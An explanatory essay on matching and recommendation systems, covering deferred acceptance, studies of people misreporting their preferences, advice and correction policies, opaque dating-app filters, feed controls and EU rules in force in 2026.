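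Deferred acceptance prevents Ines and Tariq from swapping schools because Marc has priority over Ines at Hill. The swap would give Ines and Tariq their first choices and leave Marc at Park. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) compared deferred acceptance with a rule that ignores priorities and minimises the sum of everyone's ranks. In groups of 18 people competing for places at seven schools, the average rank of the assigned school was 2.35 under that rule and 2.84 under deferred acceptance. But under the rank-minimising rule, half the participants saw someone with lower priority get a place they preferred to their own. It was also the only rule tested under which any attempts at manipulation benefited the people who made them (6 percent did).

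The American residency match, which places new doctors in hospitals, uses an adapted version of deferred acceptance. This version doesn't strictly guarantee that applicants do best by ranking honestly, but exceptions are rare in practice. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) cites simulations in which at most nine of 20,000 or more applicants a year could have gained from a dishonest list.

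Outside pressure can still discourage applicants from ranking honestly. If a doctor promises a hospital first place on her list and then matches elsewhere, the hospital may conclude that she broke her word. *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs* (2025) proposes sometimes swapping an applicant's first two choices at random, so that nobody can tell from the result whether she kept her promise. In the paper's simplified model, the gain from honest lists outweighs the harm done by the swaps. Swapping departs from the literal list but does not require guessing what the applicant wants.

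### Why people misreport anyway

Israel has used a form of deferred acceptance to assign graduate psychology places since 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarships are prestigious and carry no conditions, and programmes never see the lists, so almost everyone should rank the funded place higher. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a programme in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*. Applicants had ranked the funded place lower or left it out on 137 of them (19.5 percent).

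Every email and letter about the match advised applicants to be truthful, and a warning appeared when someone listed only one version of a programme. Even so, about half of the 137 lists left out the funded place. Applicants who explained why mostly said that their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve them. Applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely as others to make this mistake.

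The match for American medical students is decades old. In 2012, Rees-Jones surveyed 579 students after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. Seventeen percent said that their list did not show their true order of preference, though only 5 percent said the reason was strategic. Another 11 percent gave other reasons, often family or location, and some of them may have thought that "preferences" meant only professional ones. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* that 23 percent of 1,714 medical students misreported their preferences in a similar task with money at stake, just after taking part in the real match.

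The highest error rate comes from Freer and colleagues, who recruited parents and attached cash prizes to the schools. Only 26 percent of parents listed the schools in order of value under deferred acceptance, although 88 percent of all participants had passed a quiz on the rules. This result is not comparable with the Israeli figure, because they counted any departure from the right order of seven schools, while the Israeli figure covers one visible kind of mistake.

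Many misreports do no harm, since moving a school that would have rejected the applicant anyway changes nothing. Hassidim and colleagues reran the Israeli match with corrected lists and found that between 3 and 10 of 130 applicants had lost a scholarship through this mistake. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports that close to 40 percent of university applicants in Chile leave out their favourite programme. Of those, 11 percent, or about 4 in every 100 applicants overall, would have had some chance of getting in. Misreports did more harm in a laboratory experiment that Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed, where each one cost participants about a third of average earnings.

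### Correcting the lists or advising the applicants

An operator could correct these lists itself. The Israeli scholarships are the easiest case, because nearly everyone prefers the funded place, and ranking it just above the unfunded one would have helped three people. Most mistakes are harder to recognise. If the residency match moved prestigious hospitals up the lists of students who seemed to have undervalued them, it would also override students who had ranked those hospitals lower to live near their families. Applicants could not object to a correction they never saw, whereas they can ignore bad advice.

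Explaining how the procedure works is not enough to teach people that honesty is safe. Gonczarowski and colleagues taught 542 people about deferred acceptance in one of five ways. Of those who learned its steps, 76 percent could work out a result correctly on the first attempt. Yet they scored only 56 percent on a test of whether honesty is safe, compared with 54 percent for people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure. People who were given a description of the menu without the steps scored 71 percent.

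The menu description had less effect on what people did. Participants who read it submitted honest lists 59 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who had learned almost nothing. But people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test generally submitted honest lists 80 to 100 percent of the time, whichever description they had read. A clear explanation therefore seems to help mainly those who fully understand it.

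Simply telling people what to do may work better. Rees-Jones cites an experiment with a related procedure in which advice without an explanation produced more honest lists than a detailed explanation did. But the advice has to be good. In another experiment he cites, tips from earlier participants made people less honest over time. Accurate information can backfire too. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* (190researchblog) describes research in which correcting lower-ranked students' overconfidence often led them to submit more dishonest lists.

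Personalised information has had good results in real admissions. Larroucau and colleagues worked with Chile's education ministry to show applicants their chances of admission while they could still change their lists. Students whose first list would have left them without a place became 44 percent more likely to get one. Chile introduced the service nationwide in 2023, and the researchers estimate that it roughly doubled such students' chances. (One of them founded a company that has contracts with the ministry.)

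New York goes further and suggests schools. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which some applicants received a list of nearby, high-performing programmes that were very likely to admit them. Of the 444 applicants who got suggestions, 16.4 percent ranked at least one of them. Of the 822 who got none, 10.5 percent ranked a programme that the researchers would have suggested. The share who got into such a programme was 5.6 percent with suggestions and 3.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. To prevent crowding, the researchers limited how many applicants they suggested each programme to, and no programme rejected an applicant who had received it as a suggestion.

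Giving applicants better advice is the safer answer, though it leaves many mistakes uncorrected, because applicants still make the decision and can still safely list their true preferences. In course allocation, asking students to compare options could serve the same purpose.

### Results that people can check

Fixed rules also let people find out why they got their result. Hassidim and colleagues could identify the lost scholarships because they had the lists, the priorities and a procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An applicant who disputes her place could ask for the same calculation.

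If Odile's job site excludes a job because it is 41 minutes away, she can raise her limit or report an error in the journey time. She may have no single fact to correct if a model ranks the job low because people with similar histories ignored jobs like it, and the model may have changed by the time she complains.

But employers can also learn a fixed rule and write their advertisements to suit it. Deferred acceptance does not fully solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only the applicants. In theory, a school or hospital can gain by misreporting its own preferences, although it would usually need to know a lot about everyone else's.

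### Habits that people want to leave behind

A system that learns from behaviour is slow to adjust when people change what they want. Suppose Odile decides to leave payroll and asks for a job in staff training. She has years of payroll searches on the site, so a model that weighs her new request against all of them will keep recommending payroll jobs. If she clicks on a few out of habit, those clicks will reinforce the recommendations. A system that takes her stated criteria literally will switch to training jobs as soon as she edits the form.

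A system that infers preferences from behaviour can also act on preferences that its users reject. Suppose a member of a dating site says that race does not matter to him, but he has liked 12 percent of the profiles of people of his own race and 8 percent of the others. If the profiles are otherwise alike, a site that ranks them by how likely he is to like them will put everyone of his own race first. A modest difference in his behaviour then determines almost all the profiles he sees, which gives him little chance to behave differently.

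Nader and Lee (2022), in *Folk Theories and User Strategies on Dating Apps*, cite press reports of people who saw only profiles from their own race. They also quote a Tinder user who complained that the app's daily recommendations were almost all white women, although the user's own choices did not follow that pattern. Such complaints cannot establish how an app works, but an ordinary ranking could produce this result, as the arithmetic above shows.

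Taking criteria literally does not remove prejudice. When Nader and Lee surveyed 298 American Tinder users, 85 wanted a filter for race. Nader and Lee argue that filters set by users raise the same ethical concerns as filters learned from users' behaviour, so users might as well have control. This is convincing for people whose behaviour matches their stated wishes, but not for a member who says race does not matter to him and behaves as if it does. A literal system would treat him better. An operator can also refuse to offer a race filter, a decision people can at least see and debate.

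### Steering a filter that nobody can see

At the time of Nader and Lee's study, Tinder let users filter profiles only by distance, age and gender, and did not explain how it selected among the profiles that remained. Users developed their own theories. In the survey, 45 percent agreed that Tinder grouped profiles by an attractiveness score. Some Reddit users warned that liking too few people would make their profile less visible, while others warned against liking too many.

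Many of those surveyed had tried to improve their results. Forty-five percent had widened their distance limit, 22.5 percent had liked people who did not interest them, and 12.1 percent had rejected people who did interest them. About 14 percent had started a new profile, a few because they believed the app showed new profiles to more people. Most of those who widened their limits or liked people indiscriminately wanted more matches, and only a few mentioned the algorithm.

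A user who likes someone they are not interested in, for any reason, gives false information to a model that learns from likes. An opaque filter can have the same effect as immediate acceptance, because people who suspect that honest answers will count against them start giving different ones.

These tricks only increase the number of matches, but 78.3 percent of those surveyed preferred fewer, better ones. Nader and Lee found no trick for getting those. They also report that 86.2 percent preferred an app that let them filter the profiles they saw. Members of Baihe often replied to people who did not meet their stated criteria, so more filters might not improve matches, but they would give users an honest way to say what they want.

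### Controls over feeds

Some platforms now let people say in ordinary words what they want to see. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a setting called Your Algorithm, which shows users the topics it has inferred from their behaviour and lets them ask for more or less of a topic. Threads, also owned by Meta, followed in 2026 with Dear Algo. A user writes a post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days.

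Showing people what the system has inferred is useful because they can correct it. But a setting that lets them do this is less literal than a filter. If someone asks for less politics, the software still has to classify a post about rent as political or not and set how many political posts to keep. It then ranks the remaining posts much as before.

Older controls often had little effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with data from 22,722 volunteers. Compared with a button that did nothing, telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and marking a video "Not interested" prevented only 11 percent.

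The new settings could be tested in a similar way. For a week, a platform could apply the requests of a random half of volunteers, ignore those of the other half, and count the unwanted posts each group saw. It should also ask both groups whether their feeds had improved. If both groups were equally satisfied, the setting might be working mainly by making people feel in control, much as OkCupid's false match scores encouraged people to keep talking.

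### The law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A typical local job board is too small for this second requirement to apply.

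The Act does not require platforms to follow users' stated criteria. A feed of the latest posts from accounts a user follows can count as an option without profiling, even though it ignores anything else the user asks for. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users wanted the posts in such a feed almost as much as those the engagement algorithm chose. The option may also have little effect if people have to find it themselves, because few users change default settings.

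The EU has postponed the extra duties that its AI Act sets for high-risk systems, including some hiring software. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) lists certain systems for recruitment, CV screening, and assessing and selecting candidates as high-risk, along with certain uses in education. The duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, a date the European Commission also gives. Until then, a rejected applicant cannot rely on them.

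The AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system does apply, and has since 2 August 2026. An AI matchmaker that interviews members in the EU would have to make clear that it is not a person. Applicants can also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone and usually lets people contest the ones it permits. Its protection can depend on how much a recruiter really contributed to the decision, which applicants seldom know.

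### Where literal treatment fits

The case for taking criteria literally is strongest where people compete for a limited number of places, because a wrong guess about one applicant can change what others get. Literal treatment also suits limits that people set for reasons they should not have to explain. If a job seeker says she cannot work evenings, a site should not conclude from a few clicks on evening jobs that she can. The same goes for a doctor who wants to live near her parents, or a dating-site member who has decided to stop meeting smokers.

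Taking criteria literally works poorly when people are still exploring, when their request is as vague as "good battery life", or when the form leaves out something important, such as Odile's working hours. In these cases, it is useful to infer what the user wants, preferably before the search or as a suggestion they can refuse.

Many systems can combine stated criteria with predictions about what users want. A dating site could enforce members' age limits exactly and rank everyone within them by predicted mutual interest. If a member kept liking people at the top of her age range, the site could ask whether she wanted to raise the limit, and keep it unchanged if she said no.
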